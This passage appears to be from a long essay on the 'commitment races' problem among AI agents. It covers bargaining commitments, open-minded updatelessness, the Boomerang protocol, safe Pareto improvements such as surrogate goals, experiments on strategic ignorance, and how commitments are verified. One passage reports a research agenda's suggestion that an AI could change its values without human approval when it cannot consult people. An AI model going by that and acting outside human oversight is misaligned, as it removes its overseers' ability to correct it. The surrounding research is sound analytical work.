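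A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* suggested that an agent commit to a bargaining procedure. Whenever it meets a bargaining partner, the two agree on a model of the world, using what they know by then, and apply a rule such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to it. Thinking done after the commitment then still improves the model. The agents would still have to choose compatible rules and compatible ways of agreeing on a model.

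Kokotajlo thought this might be a reasonable commitment, but asked what the agent should do about a cooperative partner that didn't want to agree on a model. He also wanted a stronger reason to think the commitment was safe, because he had seen others that looked good to him turn out to be dangerous. The commenter then proposed adding a "deliberation module", a trusted part of the agent that produces and examines arguments. The agent would follow its procedure unless the other side gave reasons that convinced the module not to.

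In the earlier illustration, A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky split (0.618 each) and B on the Nash split (0.577 for A and 0.667 for B). Suppose A's module accepts that B's rule is also impartial, and the two agents toss a coin to choose between the rules. A then averages 0.598 and B averages 0.642, instead of 0 each.

But B might not be sincere. If B could get the module to accept a rule that gave B 0.9 and A 0.316, the coin toss would give B an average of 0.759 and A 0.467. The module must reject rules that someone invented for his own benefit but accept fair ones that A hadn't thought of.

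Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided that the module was neither a bully nor a coward in his sense. It should reason about principles that everyone could coordinate on, not about which answer would have the best consequences. A module that weighed consequences might treat B's threat to fight as an excellent reason to accept B's rule.

Another commenter thought conditional commitments could solve most of the problem. An agent can add a clause such as "unless I find an agent with commitment X" so that it isn't stuck with a commitment it made in ignorance. It doesn't have to think of X in advance, as long as agents who care about X can predict how it would react to learning about X. Those agents would also have a reason to correct its mistakes.

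Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to choose which conditional commitments to make. Working out the right exceptions could take a very long time. Meanwhile, the agent might realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it commits to, and be tempted to make an exception for them. In the ultimatum game, for example, an exception for proposers who have already bound themselves to demand $9 would give every proposer a reason to make that commitment. The agent may therefore want to fix its list of exceptions before it thinks of this one.

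The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that, for a similar reason, two AIs that might both lock in a demand for 60 per cent wouldn't necessarily promise to withdraw if their demands clashed.

Conditional commitments reduce the number of things an agent has to decide in a hurry. The agent can settle questions of fact later, and perhaps much of the theory of fairness too. But it is still under pressure to decide early whether to yield to an opponent who has already committed.

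### Deciding as a wiser earlier self would have wished

An updateless agent might not need a list of exceptions. When it discovered something unforeseen, it could ask what it would have planned at the outset if it had thought of this. Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop this idea in *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023). They distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from being unaware of it, as a player might be unaware of a crucial rule until halfway through a board game. They worry that commitment races could push early AI systems into adopting plans while still unaware of important possibilities, such as the ideas of fairness that other agents may hold.

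A closed-minded updateless agent ignores newly discovered possibilities and sticks to its plan. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have assigned to the new possibility at the start, then follows the plan that would have been best given those revised starting beliefs.

Their example is a version of Chicken in which a driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her plan perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if she Dares and he Swerves, −1 if she Swerves after he Dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor chooses his best response to her plan, while a "crazy" one Dares regardless of her plan.

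Suppose first that Alice knows about both types, and let *p* be the probability that her opponent is crazy. If she plans to Dare whatever he does, a normal predictor Swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she plans to Swerve when he Dares, both types will Dare and she gets −1. The second plan is better if *p* is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to Dare and is certain that her opponent will Swerve, but he Dares. It occurs to her only then that some predictors Dare regardless. Closed-minded Alice would Dare anyway. Open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have thought crazy predictors were before the game began. If her answer is 50 per cent, the plan to Dare was worth −5, which is worse than the −1 from Swerving, so she Swerves. If it is 5 per cent, the plan was worth −0.5, so she Dares and accepts the crash.

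A normal predictor can take advantage of this. If he knows that Alice will decide crazy predictors were likely enough to justify Swerving, he can make her think of them by Daring. She then Swerves and gets −1, although she would have got 0 if the idea had never occurred to her.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation while following the plan that its revised starting beliefs favour. They also describe a more guarded agent, which ignores a discovery whenever acting on it would let someone exploit the agent. In Alice's case, the guarded agent would Dare, which is worth −5 on average if half of all predictors are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable agent, which gets −1. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have planned to Swerve anyway, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too.

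Kokotajlo objected that this brings back the race in another form, because agents could adopt strange strategies that others had never considered, expecting them to revise their starting beliefs and give in. He conceded that it may be harder to change what an agent thinks it should have believed at the start than to change what it believes now. The trick also works only if the strategy is new to the other agent. Once Alice has considered crazy predictors and settled on 5 per cent, an opponent who Dares gives her no new idea and no reason to change her plan.

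An open-minded agent might still decide to close its mind. Macé and colleagues suggest it could do so because open-mindedness takes too much computation, or because it fears acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Other agents might also find a fixed plan easier to simulate, which would make the plan a more effective commitment and again give the agent a reason to stop thinking early.

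DiGiovanni accepts that this approach could prevent commitments that are foolish because an agent overlooked something, if the agent can stick to the approach and convince others that it does. If Kokotajlo's two AIs had clashed only because neither had considered the other's impartial rule, open-mindedness would have prevented the clash. But two updateless agents could still ignore each other's demands in order to protect their own bargaining power, and they would then be playing simultaneous Chicken again.

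Suppose Ann and Bob are both updateless, and each starts out believing the other is more likely than not to Swerve. Both Dare and get 0. Even if they had thought for centuries and considered every possibility, they would still crash if they judged their plans from these starting beliefs. DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that different agents' starting beliefs will match.

Open-mindedness makes it much safer to commit in a hurry. An agent can adopt it early, go on learning about fairness for as long as it likes, and act on much of what it learns. The remaining danger comes from what the agent chooses to ignore, and more time to think doesn't remove that danger.

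### Commitments that stay tentative

The proposed Boomerang protocol gives agents that have already made incompatible commitments a chance to withdraw and avoid a crash. In Chicken, it is as if each driver's thrown-away steering wheel came back after a fixed time, and the driver could either catch it or let it go for good.

The protocol needs a registry that everyone uses, such as a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) or a powerful international body. The registry records when each agent publishes a commitment, which then stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw, which it reveals afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages agents from announcing their decisions to frighten each other. An agent can make its decision depend on another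 agent's only if its own tentative period ends later.

In the proposal's example, each driver gets −100 in a crash, 10 for Daring when the other driver Swerves, and −20 for Swerving, because a driver who Swerves ends up in a shrubbery. Commitments stay tentative for one minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to Dare |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't seen Alice's commitment and publishes the same one |
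| 0:53 | Bob seals his decision to withdraw unless Alice withdraws |
| 0:55 | Alice seals her decision to confirm |
| 1:01 | Alice's tentative period ends |
| 1:02 | Bob's tentative period ends |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers, so her commitment stands and Bob's lapses |

Alice gets 10 and Bob loses 20, whereas each would have lost 100 if their commitments had been binding. Bob's decision suits him whatever Alice does. If she confirms, he loses 20 rather than 100, and if she withdraws, his own commitment stands and he gets 10. Insisting would help him only if it frightened Alice into withdrawing, and the decisions are secret to prevent that.

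Alice should confirm if she thinks the probability *q* that Bob will insist anyway is below 3/11, or about 27 per cent. Her expected payoff from confirming is 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*, while withdrawing gives her −20.

The delay could create a new race. The protocol doesn't let agents shorten the tentative period, because each would then hurry to make its commitment binding first. If agents could seal their decisions immediately, sealing one quickly would suggest that the agent intended to confirm, and agents would race to seal first. To prevent this, the registry could refuse sealed decisions until part of the period had passed.

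An optional rule lets the drivers improve on the outcome but creates another problem near the deadline. Suppose that at 0:37 Bob realises that both cars could stop. He offers to call Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she gives up her commitment. She would get 11 rather than 10, and he would lose 1 rather than 20. Bob allows Alice's decision to depend on his offer, although his new commitment becomes binding later than hers. But Alice can reject the offer in the hope of a larger payment, and Bob may not have time to make another. They are then playing a series of ultimatum games under time pressure, so the registry may also need to restrict late offers and rejections.

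A commenter objected that whoever commits first would rather make an irrevocable commitment elsewhere. A defender of the protocol replied that Alice loses nothing by using it, because her commitment becomes binding before Bob's. This is true if Bob uses it too. But if he can bind himself irrevocably outside the registry during the minute when Alice's commitment is still tentative, she will have to withdraw or crash. The protocol therefore works only if outside commitments are difficult or disadvantageous, perhaps because the other participants punish them.

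Bob might also insist on Daring after committing second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Or he could announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal it for him, which would defeat the secrecy rule. The proposal doesn't resolve either problem. The protocol also doesn't help agents that share no registry, such as distant AIs that know each other only by prediction.

The protocol doesn't stop agents from hurrying to commit first. In the example, Alice gets 10 rather than −20 because she published one second before Bob. But the drivers can also think after committing, and this extra time could be useful in real disputes, where it may take careful study to see that two commitments conflict.

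### Safe Pareto improvements

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change that does this whatever the agents' original bargaining strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, because they can keep their incompatible demands and agree only to make a clash less destructive.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld later developed the more general idea of SPIs.

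An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something extra, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about. Suppose a factory owner gives her AI a strong dislike of a harmless symbol. An extortionist who wants $5 million from her could threaten to destroy the factory, which would cost him $2 million and her $10 million, or to paint the symbol on a cliff, which would cost him $1 million and do her no harm. Suppose the AI gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time.

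| Threat | Extortionist expects | Owner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the factory | $2.9 million | −$6.5 million |
| Paint the symbol | $3.2 million | −$3.5 million |

The AI and the extortionist both do better if he threatens to paint the symbol rather than threatening the factory. But the AI must take the two threats equally seriously. If it gave in to the painting threat only half the time, the extortionist would expect just $2 million from that threat and would threaten the factory instead. If it gave in more often than before, it would encourage extortion.

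### Programs that renegotiate

Another kind of SPI takes effect only after a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In its main example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot if it expects the other to give way.

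A renegotiation program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does, the program works out whether their original instructions would lead to a clash. If they would, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both sides, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Otherwise the program follows its original instructions. Here both could propose slot 3, so each person would get 1 instead of 0.

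The programs might propose different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. For example, the first might accept only slot 1 and the second only slot 2. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. The programs then choose an outcome from the overlap.

Each program can safely accept some outcomes that give the other side no more than the 1 it would get by conceding completely. The first program can therefore accept outcomes in which its own user gets anything from 1 to 3 and the other user gets 1, and the second program can do the reverse. Both programs then accept the outcome in which each user gets 1. Neither side gains by being stubborn, because falling back to that outcome gives it no more than conceding would.

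An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players always have programs that they consider at least as good as any alternative and that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example and in the usual version of Chicken, this payoff is 1, compared with 0 after a clash. In the ultimatum game it is 0, because an efficient division can give a player nothing, so the guarantee gives no protection. It could be very valuable when a fight would be worse than surrender.

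The proof assumes that the players choose their programs independently, can read each other's code precisely and know each other's payoffs. Each player must also be certain that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or respond to the added fallback outcomes by taking a harder line. If two programs seem equally good, a player must choose the one that accepts more outcomes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to relax or examine several of these assumptions. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still hold when one agent commits before the other, but the Center hasn't fully checked this. It also thinks the published program needs changing, because the program offers the fallback even to opponents that bargain harder as a result.

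### The temptation to demand more

Agents that expect a clash to do less damage may take more risks. Suppose two drivers playing Chicken know that a fallback will give each of them 1 instead of 0 if both Dare. If *p* is the probability that the other driver Swerves, Swerving is still worth 1 + 2*p*. Daring is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, so it is better if there is any chance that the other will Swerve. Two cautious drivers who would each have got 3 by Swerving may now both Dare and each get 1.

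This doesn't contradict the definition of an SPI, which compares outcomes for a given set of original strategies. But it may make agents unwilling to take part. In DiGiovanni's example, a misaligned AI called Clippy is confident that an aligned AI called Friendly will back down. Clippy may reject a procedure for avoiding the worst conflicts because it expects Friendly to demand more once a clash is less dangerous. Friendly could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had refused, which may be harder than proving what it will do.

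The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that an agent might require of its partner. Participation independence requires the partner to make the same demand whether or not the agent takes part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence also requires this to be the demand the partner would have made if it had known in advance that the agent wouldn't take part. If a driver has to choose before learning whether there will be a fallback, and Dares only because she expects one, she meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition agents would need.

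Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study SPIs that rely on promises people can check afterwards from what happened. Checking them doesn't require inspecting a mind or a program, and courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. In one example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. Each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy, and if both send navies, they go to war.

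The countries agree to write their choices on paper and reveal them together. They commit beforehand to carry out a particular action or lottery for each combination of choices, so the choices themselves are only tokens. The lotteries can result in both countries claiming the entire seaway, which neither would do by default. They turn an original payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, which is at least *v* when *v* is 5 or less.

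| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One navy, one announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4. The countries could achieve −4 through a lottery with equal chances of war and joint control.

The formula also removes the temptation to be reckless. With or without tokens, sending the navy is the better choice if the other country is more than 10/13 likely to announce. All the payoffs change in the same proportion, so the countries will presumably make the same choices. The drawback is that their lottery will sometimes require them to fight a real war.

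Safe Pareto improvements limit the damage from early commitments without removing the reason to make them. Improvements such as surrogate goals and renegotiation can leave each side's bargaining power unchanged, which the Center on Long-Term Risk counts as an advantage. An agent that would have gained by committing first therefore still gains by doing so.

### Early choices that rule out later agreements

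The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but in its April 2026 research agenda it worries that early choices by people or AI systems could prevent them from doing so. An AI might hastily make a commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation. The organisation plans to study this risk by testing current models.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people.

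The order in which an AI makes its commitments may also matter. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands will care about the threats those demands provoke, so it has a reason to moderate them. It has less reason to do so if it sets its demands first, knowing that it will later redirect threats towards something it doesn't yet care about. Others might then refuse to cooperate with the surrogate goal. The agenda therefore warns that efforts to stop AI systems from committing too early could also delay commitments that would make SPIs possible.

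An AI can adopt a surrogate goal while it still knows little about bargaining or about whom it will face, because the goal doesn't fix what the AI will demand. But the AI may have to adopt the goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment, including the hasty ones that worry Kokotajlo.

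## Whether an agent can deliberate without learning what others have committed to

An agent would have less need for such precautions if it could think as long as it liked without learning what others had committed to. Their commitments could not influence it until it was ready to look. Lee's argument in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* depends on agents being able to do this. Schelling had recognized the advantage decades earlier in the case of a bargainer who cannot receive letters.

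### The driver in a blindfold

A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* applied the idea to Chicken. A driver can defeat the trick of removing the steering wheel by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither gains anything by removing the wheel. The commenter then gave each driver a laser scanner that beeps to show whether the other car has swerved. The drivers can now react to each other's driving but not to a missing wheel, so they are back in the original game and have no reason to commit.

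Kokotajlo answered that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. Each driver might therefore leave the scanner at home, expecting the other to bring one, and they would crash. The commenter replied that giving up the scanner helps only if the other driver knows you have done so. Otherwise, the driver just loses information that could have prevented a crash.

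The commenter thought that blindfolds would work even better between agents that can influence each other only through simulation, since either could end the game by refusing to simulate the other. Kokotajlo objected that the others can still see the agent that refuses to look. Its refusal is itself a sort of commitment, because it binds the agent to act on the beliefs it already has, in the hope that others will notice and adapt.

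Suppose Ann puts on a blindfold while believing that Bob is more likely than not to Swerve, so she will Dare. If Bob can see the blindfold and work out what she believes, he Swerves and she gets 4, just as if she had thrown out her wheel. If Bob is also wearing a blindfold and believes the same about her, they crash.

Kokotajlo is right that a blindfold is a commitment, but it is a much safer one to make in a hurry. It restricts only what a driver will find out and leaves her free to keep thinking about how to drive, whereas throwing out the wheel settles what she will do. Ann and Bob might use the time to arrive at the same rule for who gives way, though they can't check whether they have done so until both have decided.

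They also have a reason to keep the blindfolds on, because looking could cost them the bargaining power that DiGiovanni expects agents to protect.

Not looking is a disadvantage for agents that want to trade, because an agent can't accept an offer it hasn't seen. Waiting does no harm if the offer stays open, but the other side can set a deadline. Another commenter imagined an AI that is buying a used car and withdraws its offer if the seller thinks for more than ten computing cycles.

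### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Economists have tested whether people will choose not to learn what another player has committed to when not knowing would help them. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen divide 100 points in pairs. Player A demanded a number of points, and then player B did the same. If the demands totaled 100 or less, both players got what they demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing. Everyone played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners and kept the same role throughout.

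The experiment had four versions. In the first, with 74 people, B always saw A's demand before making his own. In the second, with 72 people, B decided in advance whether to see A's demand, and A learned of that decision before making the demand. In the third, with 44 people, B also decided in advance, but A didn't learn of the decision. In the fourth, with 64 people, B decided whether to see the demand only after A had made it.

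If B cares only about money and sees that A has demanded 99, he does best to ask for 1. Poulsen therefore predicted that B would refuse to look at A's demand if A would know he had refused, since both players would then probably ask for 50. If A couldn't know, B's ignorance wouldn't influence A, and B would do better to look and avoid making an incompatible demand.

The players learned to behave as predicted in both situations, but those who were better off looking learned much sooner than those who were better off not looking. Poulsen suggests that people come to the laboratory believing that information is good, which serves them well in most everyday decisions. Gehrig, Güth and Levínský (2003), in *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, similarly found that players in an ultimatum game gathered more information than was worthwhile about what the other side would get without a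 deal.

In Poulsen's experiment, it made little or no difference whether B chose before or after A's demand, as long as A couldn't see B's choice. This fits the idea of logical time.

*Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010) also studied a game in which the second player could avoid seeing the first player's demand. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports that second players in that study did so more often as they gained experience, and that the shares became more equal.

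Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, let the proposer choose whether to learn, for free, the smallest offer the responder would accept. She set this minimum at the same time as he made his choice, so he couldn't influence her by staying ignorant. If he cared only about money, he would look and offer her exactly the minimum. A responder who expected this would require nearly everything.

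Conrads and Irlenbusch found that about a third of the proposers stayed uninformed and offered half. More proposers looked at the responder's minimum as the experiment went on, but most of those who did refused to offer more than half, whatever the responder required. Free information therefore hurt proposers only slightly. Kokotajlo's consequentialists would have given in to a high minimum once they knew about it, but most of the proposers who looked did not.

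Conrads and Irlenbusch ran their own experiment with 592 people in Cologne. The proposer picked one of two offers, and the responder either accepted it or rejected it, which left both people with nothing. In one of two equally likely situations, the proposer's preferred offer gave him €6 and the responder only €1, while the other offer was nearly equal. The responder always knew which situation they were in, but the proposer could be ignorant of how an offer would affect her. The experiment is less direct evidence about commitment races because the proposer's ignorance didn't concern anything the responder had committed to, but it does show how people treat someone who has chosen not to know. The table shows how often responders were willing to accept the €1.

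| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted €1 |
|---|---|
| He knew the situation and had no choice about it | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| He didn't know and had no choice about it | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| He chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| He chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| He tried to find out and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| He didn't know, either by choice or because his attempt failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |

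The groups were small, and the difference between 40 and 58 per cent could easily be due to chance. Still, responders seem to have been most willing to give way when the proposer's ignorance was, or might have been, innocent. Lee's exception for innocent rocks would have the same effect and create the same temptation to fake innocence. About a quarter of proposers chose to stay ignorant when the responder would know whether they had found out, compared with only 12 per cent when the responder wouldn't know.

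Poulsen's first experiment was unusually reliable at keeping B from learning A's demand, because a computer withheld the number and B had little reason to expect anything but 50. But as with Lee's pie, any two demands that add up to 100 are stable, so if B has some reason to think that A will ask for 90, he does best to ask for 10, even though he hasn't seen A's demand. Hiding the demand therefore doesn't prevent B from drawing his own conclusions about it. Soto makes the same objection when he says that thinking about another agent amounts to simulating it coarsely.

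### How long to think when thinking is risky

An agent that might accidentally learn others' commitments has to weigh that risk against the benefit of further thought. To illustrate with payoffs from Chicken, suppose the agent thinks for a time *t* and then commits. With probability 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, its commitment is compatible with the other agent's and it gets 3. Otherwise they crash and it gets 0. Each extra unit of thinking time therefore cuts the chance of a crash by nearly two-thirds.

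While it is thinking, the agent may learn that the other has committed to Dare. It then Swerves and gets 1. This happens at a constant rate *r*, so the probability that it hasn't happened by time *t* is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The agent's expected payoff is

3e<sup>−*rt*</sup>(1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>) = 1 + 2e<sup>−*rt*</sup> − 3e<sup>−(*r*+1)*t*</sup>.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3(*r* + 1)e<sup>−*t*</sup> = 2*r*, so the best time to commit is

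*t* = ln(3(*r* + 1)/(2*r*)).

| *r* | Best time to commit | Chance of learning first | Chance of a crash if it commits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 99% | 61% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 67% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 24% | 6% | 2.37 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 5% | 0.7% | 2.88 |

However high *r* is, the agent should never commit before about 0.4, because until then a commitment is worth less than the payoff of 1 it would get by Swerving. As *r* falls towards zero, the best time to commit gets later without limit. Lee and Soto can both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether an agent can choose its own *r*.

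The answer depends on where the information comes from. In the model, *t* measures how much thinking the agent has done, so *r* is the risk per unit of thought. If the news comes from outside, as in a letter, an agent that thinks ten times as fast gets ten times as much thinking done before it arrives, and *r* falls to a tenth. But if the agent's own reasoning reveals the commitment, thinking faster makes the discovery come sooner, and *r* stays the same.

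Rivals will also try to raise *r* if they expect the agent to yield. Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, modelled a population in which responders have fixed minimum demands and proposers may learn those demands. The responders' share rises as proposers become more likely to get correct information, and as that information costs them less.

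In the model, enough thought eventually makes a clash very unlikely, and this assumption favors waiting. But Kokotajlo's two AIs might think for centuries and still prefer different standards of fairness. They would then gain less by waiting, and even a small risk of learning too much could be a reason to stop thinking.

### Avoiding dangerous topics

Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could reduce the risk by resolving early on to keep thinking but to put off considering what hostile or exploitative agents might do. It would first study commitment races and cooperation in general, adopt a bargaining strategy with good properties, and only then think in detail about whom it might face. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly work out if agents did this before they learned too much about one another.

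In the model, this could more than double the agent's expected payoff. Suppose *r* is 1 for most topics, but the agent can reach *t* = 2.8 by thinking about safe ones. It should then commit as soon as it runs out of safe topics, because risky thought stops being worthwhile after *t* = 1.1. Its expected payoff is 3 × 0.94, or about 2.8, instead of 1.33.

But the safe topics may not get it that far, since even studying bargaining in general reveals something about rivals. The agent also has to recognise a dangerous line of thought before seeing where it leads. A reader who wants to avoid the page that gives away a novel's ending needs someone else to mark it. Developers could do this for an AI by choosing what it studies, but an AI that learns from a large part of the internet may read about threats and commitment races before it can decide to avoid them.

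General knowledge may do less harm than this suggests, because knowing that some agents commit to Dare is different from knowing that a particular opponent has. With the payoffs used here, such knowledge weakens an agent's position only if the agent concludes that its opponent is more likely than not to Dare. An agent could therefore learn a lot about rivals in general without changing its choice, though it might not notice how close it was to changing it.

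### Making the knowledge harmless

An agent that can't avoid learning about others' commitments could instead try to lose less when it does. Suppose that in the model it gets *y* rather than 1 after learning that the other has committed to Dare. The best time to commit is then

*t* = ln(3(*r* + 1)/(*r*(3 − *y*))).

If *r* is 1, the best time is 1.1 when *y* is 1, 1.8 when *y* is 2, and 4.1 when *y* is 2.9, and it increases without limit as *y* approaches 3. An agent that loses nothing by learning of a commitment can think for as long as it likes, even if it is certain to learn of one.

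A commenter on Soto's post recommended this approach and blamed commitment races on faulty reasoning that treats accurate information about others as a hazard. The commenter advised designing an agent that no information can harm and that sensible opponents will benefit from understanding. Like the agents Yudkowsky and Samin describe, it could learn that the other driver had committed to Dare and still not have to Swerve. This might even happen only in the other driver's imagination, as he predicts how the agent would react before deciding whether to commit. If the imagined agent refuses to Swerve, he has less reason to commit.

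Soto replied that an agent can be safe from all information only if it would never gain from the ability to bind itself. He was fairly sure that this requires complete updatelessness, which he thought was a bad idea because an agent's early beliefs leave out so much. He granted that some ways of deciding might still be almost completely safe in practice.

Kokotajlo proposed a less sweeping approach, in which an agent asks whether each action it considers would mean being exploited, and rejects the action if the answer is clearly yes. The agent would also apply this check to its own reasoning, so that it couldn't argue itself into weakening the rule. An opponent who could simulate the agent might search for a kind of exploitation that the check would miss, so Kokotajlo suggested that the agent could count anything found by such a search as exploitation too. It would then be vulnerable only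 to opponents who were simulating it without its knowledge.

People sometimes resist threats they know about without being specially designed to. Kokotajlo describes a board game in which his friend Lukas said he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo heard the threat, so he couldn't avoid learning of the commitment, but he didn't comply.

Refusing to comply doesn't make the knowledge harmless if the other side carries out its threat. Suppose an agent's refusal deters a fraction *d* of the opponents who would otherwise have committed to Dare, and both drivers then Swerve. The rest have already committed and crash into the agent. The agent's average payoff across both groups is 3*d*, so refusing is better than yielding if *d* is above 1/3. If *y* is 3*d* and *r* is still 1, the best time to commit is 3.0 when refusal deters nine in ten of these opponents,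 but 1.4 when it deters half.

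## How a commitment is verified and how long that takes

When Lukas announced during the board game that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose, Kokotajlo had little evidence beyond Lukas's word. People have no strong reason to give way to a commitment they can't check, so committing first helps an agent only if the others can verify the commitment before they settle their own plans. How soon they can do that depends on what they have to inspect.

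### Comparing, proving and running programs

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be able to prove their commitments more easily than people can. Caspar Oesterheld agreed in an interview with AI risk podcast host Daniel Filan, but expects real cases to be less clear-cut. Outsiders can partly predict what the US Congress will do from its rules and its members' stated views, and they may likewise be able to partly predict what AI systems will do.

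Game theorists usually study the extreme case, in which the players hand in programs that can read each other's code in full. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by handing in a different one.

The fastest check is to compare the text of the two players' programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, letter for letter, and otherwise betrays. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, but if one of them changes anything in it, both betray. Programs twice as long take only about twice as long to compare. But two programs that behave identically fail the check if a single variable name differs, so the method suits only players who have agreed on a text in advance.

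Programs that read each other can enforce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In Chicken, a driver can always secure a payoff of 1 by Swerving. The programs could therefore enforce 3 for each driver, but could equally well enforce 4 for one and 1 for the other.

A program that searches for proofs, like FairBot, can deal with code it has never seen before, but the search can take a lot of computation. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about a million possible proofs 20 symbols long, and each further symbol doubles the number. No method can settle every question of this kind about every program. Checking a finished proof is far quicker, because the reader only has to follow it line by line. An agent that wants others to believe it can therefore find the proof itself and hand it over with its code, so that the agent that benefits does most of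 the work instead of the reader.

The reader must then trust the software that checks the proof. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven ways to make one such checker, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement. Rocq's developers have fixed these flaws. A reader can reduce the risk further by running several independently written checkers on the same proof, as users of the proof language Lean can.

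Simulating an agent requires no proof, but one run takes about as much computation as the agent's original reasoning and shows only what it does in one situation. If the agent's choice depends on thirty yes-or-no facts, checking every case by simulation takes over a billion runs, while a single proof can cover them all.

Two programs that simulate each other could also run forever. One solution is to give each program a small chance of choosing a move without simulating the other. Suppose a program for Chicken Swerves with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations always ends in a Swerve, which each program copies in turn, so both drivers get 3. The chain is 20 runs long on average. A driver whose program always Dares gets an average of only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 against this program. Halving the 0.05 probability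 makes the program harder to exploit but doubles the average length of the chain.

### Inspecting a lock

An observer can sometimes verify a commitment by inspecting the mechanism that enforces it instead of the agent's mind. Anyone can see that a driver has no steering wheel, however complicated the driver is. Schelling's house buyer is bound by a bet, so an observer can check whether the contract is valid and whether a court will enforce it. The difficulty of this check depends on the complexity of the mechanism, so a very complicated agent can make its commitment easy to verify by choosing a simple mechanism.

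Whoever verifies a commitment also has to know that the committed agent can't get around it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined a driver who throws out his steering wheel but has a friend ready to jump in with a replacement. Inspecting the car more closely wouldn't reveal the friend.

Software locks have failed in similar ways. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million. A proof that the code was correct might have prevented this. But Ethereum's users then altered the blockchain to give the investors their money back, which showed that enough users acting together could revoke a rule that had looked irrevocable. The collapse of the digital currency Terra in 2022 wiped out $45 billion of market value in less than a week. Its code did what its designers had specified, but people stopped believing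 that the currency would keep its value.

### Two demands for 60 per cent

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which the time needed for verification causes a clash. Two AIs dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands during the delay, each learns too late that the demands add up to 120 per cent.

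The Center gives no figures for the delay. Suppose each AI picks a moment at random during a 30-day month and locks in its demand then, unless it has already verified that the other has done so. If verification takes *d* days, they clash when the two moments are less than *d* days apart, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *d*/30)².

| Time needed to verify | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3% |
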